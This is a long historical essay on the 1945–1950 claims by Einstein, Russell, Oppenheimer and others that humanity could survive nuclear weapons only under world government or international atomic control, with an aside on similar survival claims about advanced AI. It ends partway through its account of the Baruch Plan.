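# The claim of 1945–1950 that humanity could survive nuclear weapons only under world government, and what it shows about lists of requirements for surviving advanced AI

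## What were people asking for when they called for world government after Hiroshima?

Between 1945 and 1950 many scientists, writers and politicians, most of them American, argued that humanity could survive nuclear weapons only if states handed over their means of making war to some authority above them. Albert Einstein was the most famous. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell took the same view, and so at various times did J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. No such authority was created, and as of December 2026 nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. People now make the same kind of claim about advanced artificial intelligence, naming something humanity must have in order to survive it.

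On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped one on Nagasaki. The two bombs killed more than 100,000 people. Air forces had burned out whole cities earlier in the war, but they usually needed hundreds of bombers, and a defender who shot down a tenth of them on every raid could make the losses too heavy for the attacker to continue. Against atomic bombs, a defender who stopped nine aircraft in ten would still lose the city to the tenth. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*, an introduction to the 2007 reissue of a 1946 book, Ivan Oelrich recalls that the scientists who built the bomb believed early on that no defence would ever be adequate once a single aircraft, and later a single missile, could destroy a city. They also thought there was no secret to guard, since any technically advanced country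 with enough resources could repeat their work. According to Gallup's *Timeline Of Polling History*, 65% of Americans said in 1945 that the United States would not be able to keep the secret.

### Three demands under one name

World government here means an authority above all states that can make and enforce law on security matters and that holds the major weapons. People who used the phrase in the 1940s meant at least two versions of it, and they often confused both with a third proposal that was not a world government.

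The most ambitious version was a full world state with the broad powers of a national government. A committee of scholars under Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, drafted a constitution for a "Federal Republic of the World". According to a 2023 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, even Edward Teller, the physicist who pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, praised the draft in 1948.

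Most of the organised movement wanted world federalism, a world government with only limited, constitutionally defined powers. The federation would prevent war between states and leave other matters to them. Einstein proposed giving it power only over security and over a few conditions within states that could lead to war. Cord Meyer, a young Marine veteran who became the movement's main spokesman, thought the world was obviously too disunited for anything more centralised.

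International control of atomic energy was an even narrower proposal. An international body would own, run or inspect atomic materials and plants, while states would otherwise stay sovereign and keep their armies. Oppenheimer put most of his effort into this proposal, and the United States presented a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946.

These demands were easy to confuse because the same people moved between them in the same paragraph. *Atom Bomb*, an editorial in The Nation (18 August 1945), first asked for the United Nations to become trustee of the bomb, then dismissed this as far too little and demanded a World Government with final control over atomic energy. "We face a choice between one world or none," it said. Oppenheimer told newspaper readers in 1946 that the control plan would set up a world government "in the field of atomic energy", a loose use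 of the term. In November 1945 scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime bomb programme had enriched uranium, called for "international control with teeth in it". Four Oak Ridge scientists also wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics, mostly American and British, saying that only a world government would be enough and that every nation must give up its power to declare war and keep armies. More than 100 replied, according to an article in Inkstick, an online magazine on foreign policy.

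The difference matters for judging whether the claim was right. A world government that held the weapons would include international control, so if humanity can survive without international control, it can also survive without world government. But surviving without world government would not show that humanity can survive without international control.

### A remedy older than the bomb

People were calling for a world federation long before Hiroshima. *The United World Federalists*, Yoder's history of the movement, goes back to 1910, when Theodore Roosevelt recommended the American constitution to the Nobel Committee as a model for "a species of world federation". A World-Federation League started in the same year. The idea faded after the First World War and came back with the Second.

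The best-selling book to spread the idea was *One World* (1943), an account of a trip around the world by Wendell Willkie, the Republican who lost the 1940 presidential election. *Who's Afraid of World Government?* (Wittner 2009) reports that it sold two million copies within two years and that more than a hundred newspapers ran it in serial or shortened form. In 1942, sixteen-year-old Harris Wofford had founded the Student Federalists, which grew to 367 chapters in schools and colleges. A few months before the first atomic test in July 1945, the publisher and writer Emery Reves published *The Anatomy of Peace*, in which he argued that only enforceable law above the nations could end war. Almost no one who read these books before August 1945 had heard of an atomic bomb.

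Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, had already written in 1943 that world citizenship was "not only possible but mandatory". After Hiroshima he wrote a long editorial, "Modern Man is Obsolete", and demanded immediate world federation. In October 1945 twenty prominent Americans, including Einstein, the novelist Thomas Mann and a Supreme Court justice, called for a "Federal Constitution of the World".

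For these people, the bomb added urgency to a conclusion they had already drawn from two world wars. The conclusion may still be right, but their agreement is weak evidence about what the weapon itself required, since many of them would have said much the same without it. The bomb scientists reasoned from the weapon, and they first concluded that nuclear energy needed international control. The Jeffries Report, written in 1944 by a group of them that included Enrico Fermi and James Franck, called for "efficient international supervision" of nuclear energy before anyone had built a bomb. Several of the scientists later came to support world government.

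### The book, the film and the organisations

Soon after the war, scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists to press for a public debate. William Higinbotham, its first chairman, feared that the group would dissolve as its members went back to their universities, so he enlarged it into the Federation of American Scientists, which was open to scientists of every kind.

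Its first formal publication was *One World or None* (1946), a one-dollar paperback edited by Dexter Masters and Katharine Way that sold 100,000 copies. TIME's review, *World War III Preview*, counted 17 contributors, including five Nobel prizewinners, and called the book "a calm, hair-raising warning". Much of the book was instruction. Eugene Wigner explained how the bomb worked, Philip Morrison described what a small one would do to New York, and Louis Ridenour explained why a defence against missiles would be so hard to build. The essays made different political proposals. Einstein suggested a supranational army, while Szilard wanted an international corps of scientists to monitor armaments.

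Oelrich admired the book but thought it misjudged the political future. None of its contributors foresaw a world divided between two superpowers; they seem to have pictured several wary nuclear powers in shifting alliances, as before 1914. He found the title "quaintly anachronistic" by 2007 and wrote that nuclear dangers did not require a world government. The organisation that published the book printed this assessment at the front of it.

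A nine-minute film with the same title came out in 1946. It uses animation to explain atomic energy and show what a bomb would do to an American city. Philip Ragan produced it for the National Committee for Atomic Information, and the radio commentator Raymond Gram Swing narrated. According to the National Film Preservation Foundation's catalogue note, *One World or None*, Swing tells the audience that the only defence is for the world community to come together and seek control of atomic weapons. This is a call for international control, though the title suggests world government.

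Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946, with Einstein as chairman. Its only members were its trustees, of whom there were never more than eight. It existed mainly to raise money for public education, with a target of a million dollars. At first it advocated international control of atomic energy, but by 1947 it was advocating world government.

Five groups (Wittner counts six) merged in North Carolina in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists, the movement's mass organisation. Its full name included its programme, "For World Government With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War".

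### How many people agreed

The merging groups had about 18,000 members between them. Yoder puts membership in 1949 at 45,000, in 720 local chapters, and Wittner puts it at 47,000. Draper (1949), a socialist hostile to the movement, put the claimed membership at 30,000 or 40,000 in *World Government* and noted that about eight groups were competing within the movement. Even the higher figures come to roughly one American in three thousand.

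The movement had much more support among officeholders than that suggests. By mid-1949 twenty state legislatures had passed resolutions for world government. Forty-five national organisations, including the United Auto Workers and the Young Republicans, had endorsed turning the United Nations into one. A 1949 House resolution to make world federation a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy had 91 sponsors by Wittner's count, 64 of them Democrats, and 22 of the 96 senators sponsored one in the Senate. Connecticut's voters had backed the federalists' position in a 1948 referendum by 130,548 to 11,467.

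Poll results on world government depend heavily on the question asked. The National Opinion Research Center's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947) collects most of the relevant polls with their wording. *American Attitudes* (Stein, 1947) gives the full percentages for a poll that Elmo Roper ran for *Fortune* magazine, and *The Context for UNA-USA Programs and Activities* (Elmendorf and Sun, 2015) reports the result when Gallup asked Americans its question again in 1955.

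| Date | Pollster | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1946 | Gallup | Should the United Nations "be strengthened to make it a world government", with control of all nations' armed forces, American ones included? | Yes 54%, no 24%, undecided 22% | National Opinion Research Center |
| August 1946 | Roper | If every other country did so too, would you be willing for the United States to give up its army and navy and contribute to "an international police force"? | Willing 52%, not willing 33%, undecided 15% | National Opinion Research Center |
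| September 1946 | National Opinion Research Center | Which gives the best chance of peace: a United Nations "strong enough to prevent all countries" from making atomic bombs and rockets, or staying ahead in making them? | Stronger United Nations 67%, staying ahead 28% | National Opinion Research Center |
| Early 1947 | Roper for *Fortune* | Should America form separate alliances, go on relying on the United Nations, or "start plans for a world government"? | Alliances 10%, United Nations 55%, world government 17% | Stein |
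| 1955 | Gallup | Same as August 1946 | Yes 40%, no 42%, undecided 18% | Elmendorf and Sun |

The 54% that advocates like to quote is genuine, but Gallup's interviewers offered no alternative except "no". When Roper's interviewers offered the existing United Nations as a middle course, a majority chose it and only 17% chose world government. The National Opinion Research Center concluded that Americans had given "no consistent approval to the idea of genuine world government", and observed that majorities shrank as proposals for disarmament and a world police force became more specific.

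Longer interviews from the same summer give more reason to doubt that the 54% reflected firm support. Eberhart (1947), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that people surveyed in June and August 1946 overwhelmingly opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb. Most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreigners. A third could not say even vaguely what the United Nations was for. Half said that the bomb did not worry them at all. "I let the government worry about it," one told the interviewer. Probably a majority liked the sound of a world government in August 1946, but far fewer wanted what Einstein wanted.

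### What "only" commits a person to

Advocates usually presented world government as the only option. Vernon Nash, one of the federalists, wrote that "There is now no other choice possible," and Yoder thinks it almost impossible to exaggerate how much the movement rested on that feeling. Einstein called an eventual world state "necessary for survival".

Read literally, this claim states a necessary condition, something without which the outcome cannot occur. If someone says you need the key to get into a locked house, and one person climbs in through a window, the statement is false, however many others have used the key. The window is a substitute, meaning something else that does the job of the supposedly necessary thing. The climber has not shown that the key is useless or that the next person to use the window won't fall.

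### Timeline, 1945–1950

- **16 July 1945:** The United States tests the first atomic bomb in New Mexico.
- **6 and 9 August 1945:** American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **18 August 1945:** *The Nation* calls for a World Government.
- **October 1945:** Twenty prominent Americans call for a world federal constitution. The United Nations Charter takes effect on the 24th.
- **November 1945:** Scientists at Oak Ridge demand international control above national sovereignty.
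- **1946:** The book and the film *One World or None* appear.
- **May 1946:** Einstein and Szilard found the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists.
- **June 1946:** The United States presents the Baruch Plan to the United Nations.
- **August 1946:** Gallup finds 54% in favour of making the United Nations a world government.
- **February 1947:** Five groups merge as the United World Federalists.
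- **October 1947:** Einstein urges world government in an open letter to the United Nations General Assembly.
- **November 1948:** Connecticut votes for the federalists' position by more than eleven to one.
- **June 1949:** Eight thousand people rally in Madison Square Garden for the world federation resolution in Congress.
- **29 August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **25 June 1950:** The Korean War begins.

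## Why did leading physicists think humanity could not survive without it?

The physicists expected sovereign states to keep fighting wars and the next great war to be atomic, and they saw no defence against the bomb. They usually predicted the end of civilisation, and few predicted human extinction. They disagreed about how soon the end would come and what would prevent it, and some contradicted themselves on these points.

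### The six statements

The physicists' own shortest version of the argument is a list that Einstein and his colleagues on the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists presented in November 1946. The list in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) comes to this:

1. Atomic bombs are now cheap to make in large numbers, and they will become more destructive.
2. There is no military defence against them, and nobody should expect one.
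3. Other nations can rediscover the secret processes for themselves.
4. Preparing for atomic war is futile, and the attempt would ruin the social order.
5. If war breaks out, the combatants will use atomic bombs, which "will surely destroy our civilization".
6. There is no solution except international control of atomic energy and, "ultimately", the elimination of war.

The committee presented all six statements as facts. Physicists had real authority on how cheap the bombs would be, whether anyone could stop them, and whether other countries could copy them. They had no more authority than anyone else who had thought hard about it on what preparation would do to society or what governments would do in a war. The list doesn't mention world government or claim that war will come. The fifth statement begins with "if", so a reader could accept the whole list and still hope that governments would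 have the sense not to fight.

The committee also used the word "only" rather loosely. Arms Control Today's *Once More Into the Breach* (2021) quotes another appeal, in which the members wrote that "our only security" lay in the public's understanding of atomic energy. Taken literally, that would make public education a necessary condition too, but presumably nobody on the committee meant it that way.

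### The argument in full

Two more premises turn the list into an argument for world government. One is that armed sovereign states sooner or later fight, and the other is that only an authority above them can stop it. The whole argument then runs:

1. The American monopoly of the bomb will not last.
2. No defence or preparation can protect a country from atomic attack.
3. Sovereign states with their own armed forces sooner or later fight one another.
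4. In a great war, states able to make atomic bombs will use them, whatever they promised beforehand.
5. Such a war would destroy civilisation.
6. Only an authority above states, with its own law and overwhelming force, can end war between them.

The first five premises imply that a world of armed sovereign states will sooner or later destroy its civilisation. Together with the sixth, they imply that civilisation can last only under world government. The logic is sound enough that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. However, this argument is a reconstruction, and several of the best-known advocates did not fully accept every premise.

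The claim that atomic war would come "sooner or later" depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of war is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one is about 90% over ten years (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times), about 37% over a century, and less than 1% over five centuries. A small risk that never falls makes war practically certain eventually, though nobody can say when. But if the risk began at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of never having an atomic war would be about 82%. People who said "sooner or later" were therefore assuming that nothing short of world government could keep pushing the annual risk down.

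### Why the monopoly would end and no defence would come

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory gave the most careful defence of the first two premises, five weeks before the first atomic test. James Franck chaired the group, Szilard was a member, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the report. They wrote to the Secretary of War, mainly to argue against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) also examined the ways the United States might hope to stay safe after the war, and found a flaw in each.

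Secrecy would fail because the basic science was common knowledge. The Russians had understood it in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Buying up the world's uranium would fail too. The largest known deposits were in friendly countries, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large reserves of its own. The group expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

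America could still try to deter attack with the threat of retaliation, by building more and better bombs than anyone else. Franck and his colleagues considered this and rejected it. They thought a rival who feared being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first, since no other kind of warfare favoured the attacker so heavily. Agents could hide bombs in every major American city and set them off at the same moment. The survivors would then have to fly their own bombs to an enemy whose people and factories might be spread over a huge territory.

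That is a good argument if the first strike cripples the victim's ability to retaliate. In 1945, when a nuclear force meant a few bombs and some bomber bases, it was reasonable to think it would. The argument does not apply to a country whose retaliatory force can survive the attack.

They thought one other form of protection might work, which was breaking up the cities. They estimated that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy over ten square miles of city, and a country that used ten tons of atomic explosive in a surprise attack could destroy 500 square miles or more. As things stood, an attacker could easily pick a hundred blocks of five square miles each whose loss would stagger the nation. But the United States had about six million square miles. If it scattered its people and industry until no 500 square miles mattered enough, an attack would not be worthwhile.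 The group admitted that this would be enormously difficult, but still called it the only effective alternative to international control that they knew of.

So the scientists who first set out the argument also named an alternative to international control, which on their account was necessary only if Americans were unwilling to disperse their cities. The Emergency Committee seems to answer this point in its fourth statement, seventeen months later, because it rejects preparation as both futile and ruinous. Einstein (1947) had a further objection. He wrote in *Atomic War or Peace* that he was glad the country had not dispersed its industries, because the rest of the world would have concluded that Americans were resigned to atomic war and preparing for it.

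Franck's group did not think world government was strictly necessary either. They wrote that protection from atomic attack "can only come from the political organization of the world", and they would have liked an authority that made all resort to force impossible. Without one, they thought, a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race could still turn nations away from mutual destruction, as long as it relied on working controls and not on signatures.

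### Why states would fight, and fight with atomic bombs

The third premise was a generalisation from history rather than a result from physics, and its defenders could point to two world wars in thirty-one years. In January 1946 Einstein called the prevention of war "a virtual impossibility" as long as sovereign states kept their own armaments (Teaching Social Studies, *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*). Szilard's reason was that great powers would continue to have conflicts of interest, and no world authority existed that could judge these disputes and enforce its decisions (Common Dreams). In 1947 he also worried that within a few years some Yugoslav general or American admiral might bungle the world into war.

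Russell took his version from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all and escape it by submitting to a sovereign. *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short* (Trainer, 2005) traces this debt through Russell's career. Russell was mostly critical of Hobbes, but he thought that any valid argument Hobbes had made for government applied equally to international government. He wrote in 1945 that while states existed and fought each other, "only inefficiency can preserve the human race". Hobbes had not drawn that conclusion, and Trainer notes that Hobbes despaired of ever putting a sovereign over the states.

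The historical record supports this premise well, up to a point. Armed states have fought again and again when at least one of them thought it could gain from war. But in 1945 the record could not show what states would do once each expected to lose its cities in the first days of a war, because no state had yet been in that position. Everyone who made the argument was extrapolating from states that had not faced this threat, and some of them may have noticed. Einstein ended his 1945 article by saying that the bomb might "intimidate the human race" into putting its affairs in order. If fear of the bomb could push governments into federation, it could presumably also deter them from war.

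The fourth premise, that the combatants would use the bomb, deserves more attention than it gets because it separates the case for world government from the case for international control. Inspecting uranium might be enough if states would keep a promise not to make or use atomic bombs even in the middle of a great war, but if they would break it, humanity has to abolish war itself.

Russell was sure that states would break a ban on nuclear weapons. In a speech to the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, reprinted in *Has Man a Future?* (Russell, 1961), he saw no use in "paper prohibitions", because a state seriously thinking of war would lose more by obeying the ban than by breaking it. He and Einstein made the same point about hydrogen bombs in their 1955 manifesto. In the passage reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, they predicted that both sides would start making the bombs as soon as war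 broke out, since a side that made them would be bound to defeat a side that did not.

The Franck Report already contained a counterexample of a sort. It observed that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but was not using them, and that in recent polls the public disapproved of using gas even to hurry the victory over Japan. The report raised this to show how Americans might feel about the atomic bomb, but it also shows that a country can fight a huge war to the end and leave a horrible weapon in storage. I would not press the comparison very far, since Russell's reasoning was about a weapon that would decide the war, which gas was never going to do.

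### Why treaties would not be enough

Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* supplied most of the reasoning for the sixth premise. Common Dreams describes his central point as being that only a world federation can make law that binds individuals and not just governments. An authority can send the police to punish a person, but to punish a state it has to blockade it or fight it, so enforcing the law means another war. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, the newspaper version of his 1945 article, Einstein said that he had no gift for explaining such things to large numbers of people, and recommended Reves's book.

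The new United Nations fell far short of this standard. The Nation quoted the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow as saying that the big nations "created an organization and made laws from which they are exempt". Einstein thought ordinary treaties were no better. In a passage quoted in Open Culture's *When Albert Einstein Championed the Creation of a One World Government* (2017), he wrote that as long as governments regarded atomic arms as vital to their security, "no nation will give more than lip service to international treaties".

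Russell also compared nuclear weapons to gunpowder, in a passage Trainer quotes. Medieval barons could defy the king from their castles until artillery could knock the castles down, and after that they had to obey. Russell thought nuclear weapons had to bring sovereign states under a world government in the same way. The comparison works less well when several states have nuclear weapons of their own.

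Norman Cousins hardly argued for the premise. He saw no point in discussing the difficulties of world government, because there was "need only to ask if we can afford to do without it". That is a reason to want world government badly, but it does not show that world government would work or that nothing else would.

The other arguments for this premise, the least supported of the six, have the same gap. Reves and Russell gave decent reasons to think that a well-armed world government could prevent war, though Russell and Einstein both admitted that a badly designed one might not. They mostly relied on the weakness of treaties and the United Nations to argue that nothing else could prevent war. Franck and his colleagues had considered the same weapon and thought that an agreement with inspections might be enough.

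### Einstein expected an enormous war, not extinction

Einstein sometimes spoke as if the whole species were at stake. In a September 1945 interview quoted in Teaching Social Studies, he called world government the "only salvation" for civilisation and humanity. In his essay for *One World or None*, he was "convinced there is only one way out", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. But he made a different prediction in his two long articles on the subject for the *Atlantic Monthly*.

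In his 1945 article, Einstein was certain that war would come, though he did not say when. He thought an atomic war would kill perhaps two-thirds of the people on earth, or about one and a half billion at the time, but would not wipe out civilisation, because enough thinking people and books would be left to start again. To prevent such a war, he wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to commit all their military strength to a world government, with the Soviet Union writing the first draft of its constitution. He wanted this done quickly because he expected other countries to learn the secret of the bomb.

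By 1947 he was gloomier, and thought another war was likely to bring destruction on a scale that people could hardly conceive and that "little civilization would survive it". He still ruled out a chain reaction that would destroy the planet, reasoning that if an atomic explosion could start one, cosmic rays would already have done so. He now preferred a world government with powers only over security. Its members would keep only local police, pool the rest of their forces, and mix the regiments so that soldiers did not serve only in their own countries. If the Russians refused to join, he thought the others should begin without them and keep a place open, though he admitted that this was dangerous.

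Two points in Einstein's 1947 article fit badly with the idea that humanity could not survive without a world government. First, he thought the United States had to keep stockpiling atomic bombs, solely to deter an atomic attack by another country. He meant this as a stopgap, but by relying on deterrence he conceded that it could work for a while, and he did not say for how long. Second, he believed that world government was "certain to come in time". If people did not create it by agreement, the victor of the next world war would create it by force. Szilard saw the choice in much the same way, as a matter of whether the world could get its government without a third world war first.

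Einstein thought a world government formed by agreement was necessary to avoid a war that would kill most people alive. If a world government is coming whether or not countries agree to it, humanity cannot perish for lack of one.

Einstein's exact words should not carry too much weight. Time reported that Raymond Swing, the radio commentator who narrated the film *One World or None*, had ghost-written the 1945 article, and the Emergency Committee's reprint of Einstein's *Atomic War or Peace* credits him "as told to Raymond Swing". The two-thirds figure was clearly a guess, whoever phrased it. But when Einstein issued a statement that autumn to correct misreadings of the 1945 article, he explained his views on the secret of the bomb and on military control and did not revise the estimate of the dead.

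### Oppenheimer agreed, and worked on something smaller

In June 1946, Oppenheimer wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that "many have said" there could be no permanent peace without world government, and that without peace there would be atomic warfare. "I think one must agree with this," he wrote. He used the same words to agree with Reves that nobody could outlaw weapons or prevent war unless international law applied to citizens as federal law does.

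His claim is weaker than it seems. He says world government is necessary for *permanent* peace, but he does not say how soon it is needed. He names atomic warfare as the outcome to avoid, but in these sentences he does not estimate how many people would survive it. The rest of the article defended international control, the plan for a single agency to run the world's atomic industry.

Later writers disagree about whether Oppenheimer supported world government. Common Dreams counts him among its leading proponents. The Global Governance Forum holds that he never supported establishing a world state, and that he thought the atomic agency could work without any immediate change to the United Nations veto. These accounts can both be right, because he seems to have accepted world government as the eventual goal and put his effort into the first step. He wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*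 that the real problem was "the elimination of war", and in 1948 he described the atomic plan as a pattern that might spread to the rest of international law. He must then have thought that the first step was worth something by itself, at least as a way to gain time.

### Russell set a deadline and later dropped it

Russell, a philosopher rather than a physicist, made the most exact claims and had held the view longest. By 1950, when he lectured in Sydney on the obstacles to world government, he had been arguing for more than thirty years that lasting peace needed an international authority with sole control of the major weapons.

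Russell (1945) was writing *The Atomic Bomb*, his first article on the subject, when he heard about Nagasaki. He told the readers of a Glasgow socialist paper that either "we shall all perish" or people would have to acquire a little common sense. A few lines later, though, he wrote that if both sides used atomic bombs, he expected every large city, laboratory and centre of government to be destroyed. The survivors would live in small farming communities, as people did in the Dark Ages, and would presumably lack the skill to make more bombs. "Either war or civilization must end," he wrote, and ending war required an international authority that alone could make the bombs, held all the uranium and had enough troops to guard both.

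He called this Utopian in the same article and described two other routes. America could force the rest of the world to disarm while it still had a nuclear monopoly, or one power could emerge from the next war strong enough to dominate everyone else. So he thought a monopoly of force was necessary. He preferred one based on consent, but wrote in 1948 that preventing war did not require consent.

His best-known version is the opening of "The Future of Mankind", an essay of 1950. By the end of the twentieth century, he predicted, one of three things would have happened:

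- human life would have ended;
- a catastrophe would have killed most people and thrown the survivors back into barbarism;
- a single government with a monopoly of the major weapons would rule the world.

Russell had made this prediction by 1948, when *Der Weg zum Weltstaat* gave German readers the same three outcomes and the same deadline. The 1950 essay makes an exception in case something "unforeseeable" happens, and UnHerd (2021) takes up that exception when it asks why none of the three outcomes came about.

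If the clause covers any fourth outcome, no outcome could prove Russell's forecast wrong. On a more natural reading, he meant that no development a well-informed person could foresee in 1950 would bring civilisation to the year 2000 without a world government. The clause then does not cover deterrence, which Russell could foresee but did not expect to last. Franck's group had considered deterrence in 1945, and Einstein had recommended it as a stopgap in 1947.

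Eleven years later, in a chapter of *Has Man a Future?* on the long-term conditions of survival, Russell changed the claim. He asked whether "scientific man" could survive, rather than whether human beings could, since a few might live on without any of the apparatus of civilisation. He answered that scientific man could survive only if a single authority held all the major weapons and was strong enough to crush any rebellion within days. He called this "an absolutely indispensable condition" for the continued existence of a world with scientific skill.

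That is Russell's strongest wording, and the weapons had become worse. He cited an estimate by the chemist Linus Pauling that six billion dollars, a twentieth of the world's yearly spending on arms, would buy enough cobalt bombs to kill everyone on earth. But he no longer set a deadline. He now allowed that scientific man might get through ten years, or even a hundred, "by means of expedients and by the help of luck", and denied only that the luck could last for ever. In his autobiography, at the end of the 1960s, he was milder again and described only what he himself could think of, writing that he found it "difficult to see any other way" for mankind to survive.

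### How the versions compare

| Version | What was necessary | To avoid what | By when | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues, 1945 | An inspected agreement against a nuclear arms race; the only known alternative was to disperse the cities | Destruction of the United States and mutual destruction generally | Before the arms race got going | Sure of the race, tentative about the remedy |
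| Emergency Committee, 1946 | International control, and ultimately an end to war | The end of civilisation | No date | "No solution" except this |
| Einstein, 1945 | World government by agreement among the three great powers | A war that might kill two-thirds of humanity | Quickly, while the secret held | War "sure to come" |
| Einstein, 1947 | World government limited to security, without Russia if need be | A war that little civilisation would survive | No date | World government certain in the end, by agreement or conquest |
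| Oppenheimer, 1946 | World government | Atomic warfare | No date | "One must agree" |
| Russell, 1945 | One authority with all the bombs, or one dominant power | A return to the Dark Ages | Within a few years | Flat either/or |
| Russell, 1948 and 1950 | One government with all the major weapons | Extinction or barbarism | The end of the twentieth century | Certain, barring the "unforeseeable" (1950) |
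| Russell, 1961 | One authority with all the major weapons | The end of scientific civilisation | No date; luck might hold for a century | "Practically certain" |

Russell's 1950 forecast is the boldest of these because it specifies the arrangement, the alternatives and the year. His 1961 restatement sounds firmer but is much harder to disprove, since no number of peaceful years could contradict it outright. Franck and his colleagues made the most modest claim, and only they said what a country should do if it could not get what they thought it needed. Einstein's position in 1945 was unusual because he was as sure as anybody that the war would come, but expected civilisation to recover from it.

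## What was put to governments, and why was it not adopted?

No great power ever proposed a plan for world government to the others. From June 1946 to May 1948 they negotiated over international control of atomic energy, the more limited measure that Franck's group and Oppenheimer had favoured, but could not agree even on that. World government got no further than a constitution drafted by professors and some resolutions in American legislatures.

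### A commission in need of a plan

The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control on 15 November 1945. Stalin agreed in December that the United Nations should study the matter, and on 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council, plus Canada. According to the commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), it was instructed to spread basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protect states that kept the rules from states that broke them.

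The United States had no settled plan to offer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode written with later technologies in mind, describes several American drafts. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, proposed sharing scientific information first, then bringing in inspectors, and finally converting the American bombs to peaceful uses. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. They asked a small board of consultants, whose leading physicist was Oppenheimer, to work out the details. The board finished in March.

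### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard. They had started with the obvious plan of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check.

Their technical objection was that making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs share most of their steps, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to find out what the owner meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant separating uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and could not look for a process they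 had never heard of.

The consultants gave more weight to a political objection. If every country ran its own atomic industry and merely promised not to make bombs, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would be a reason to cheat. They thought no system of policing, however ingenious, could withstand that pressure.

### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

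Their solution was to take the dangerous work away from states altogether. In a chapter that Atomic Archive also reproduces, they called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. That gave them this list:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
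- enriching uranium-235;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have a monopoly on all of these. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, do all the mining, and own the refineries, stockpiles, separation plants and large reactors. It would also do its own research on explosives, so that nobody could surprise it with a new method. States and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and research, and run small research reactors and some power reactors, under licence and with material leased from the Authority.

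Ownership was supposed to make the inspectors' job manageable. If only the Authority could mine uranium, inspectors would no longer need to determine what a national mine was for, because any such mine would be a violation. The consultants called the opening of one a "red light" that required no further evidence. They admitted that someone might still hide a single operation, but thought nobody could hide every step from mine to bomb on a threatening scale.

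The Authority would have had no army. The consultants accepted that it could not defend a plant against the country around it, and they thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. In the chapter on organisation, also on Atomic Archive, they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations in a "strategic balance". If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, and it would take anybody a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. This comes close to deterrence, except that the bombs would still have to be made. Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser, called the plan "an embryo of world government" in *A forerunner of the NPT?*, his 1986 memoir of the negotiations. But the Authority would have had nothing like the overwhelming force that Einstein and Russell thought a world government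 needed.

The licensed power reactors were safe only if the Authority could "denature" their fuel by adding something that made it unsuitable for explosives and was hard to remove. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible in the way the consultants believed. The consultants had expected licensed reactors to supply about half of all atomic power. They had also insisted that the classification of activities as safe or dangerous should change as knowledge grew. The plan might therefore have survived the mistake, but the Authority would have had to own much more of the industry.

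The consultants fixed only part of the timetable. Control of raw materials had to come first because everything else depended on it, but governments would negotiate when the United States would hand over its plants and bombs. The consultants reassured Americans in the chapter on the transition that the facilities would remain on American soil throughout. If the plan broke down halfway, the United States would therefore be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which a Soviet official could read as a warning.

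### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and rewrote parts of it. He presented the result on 14 June 1946, at the Commission's first meeting.

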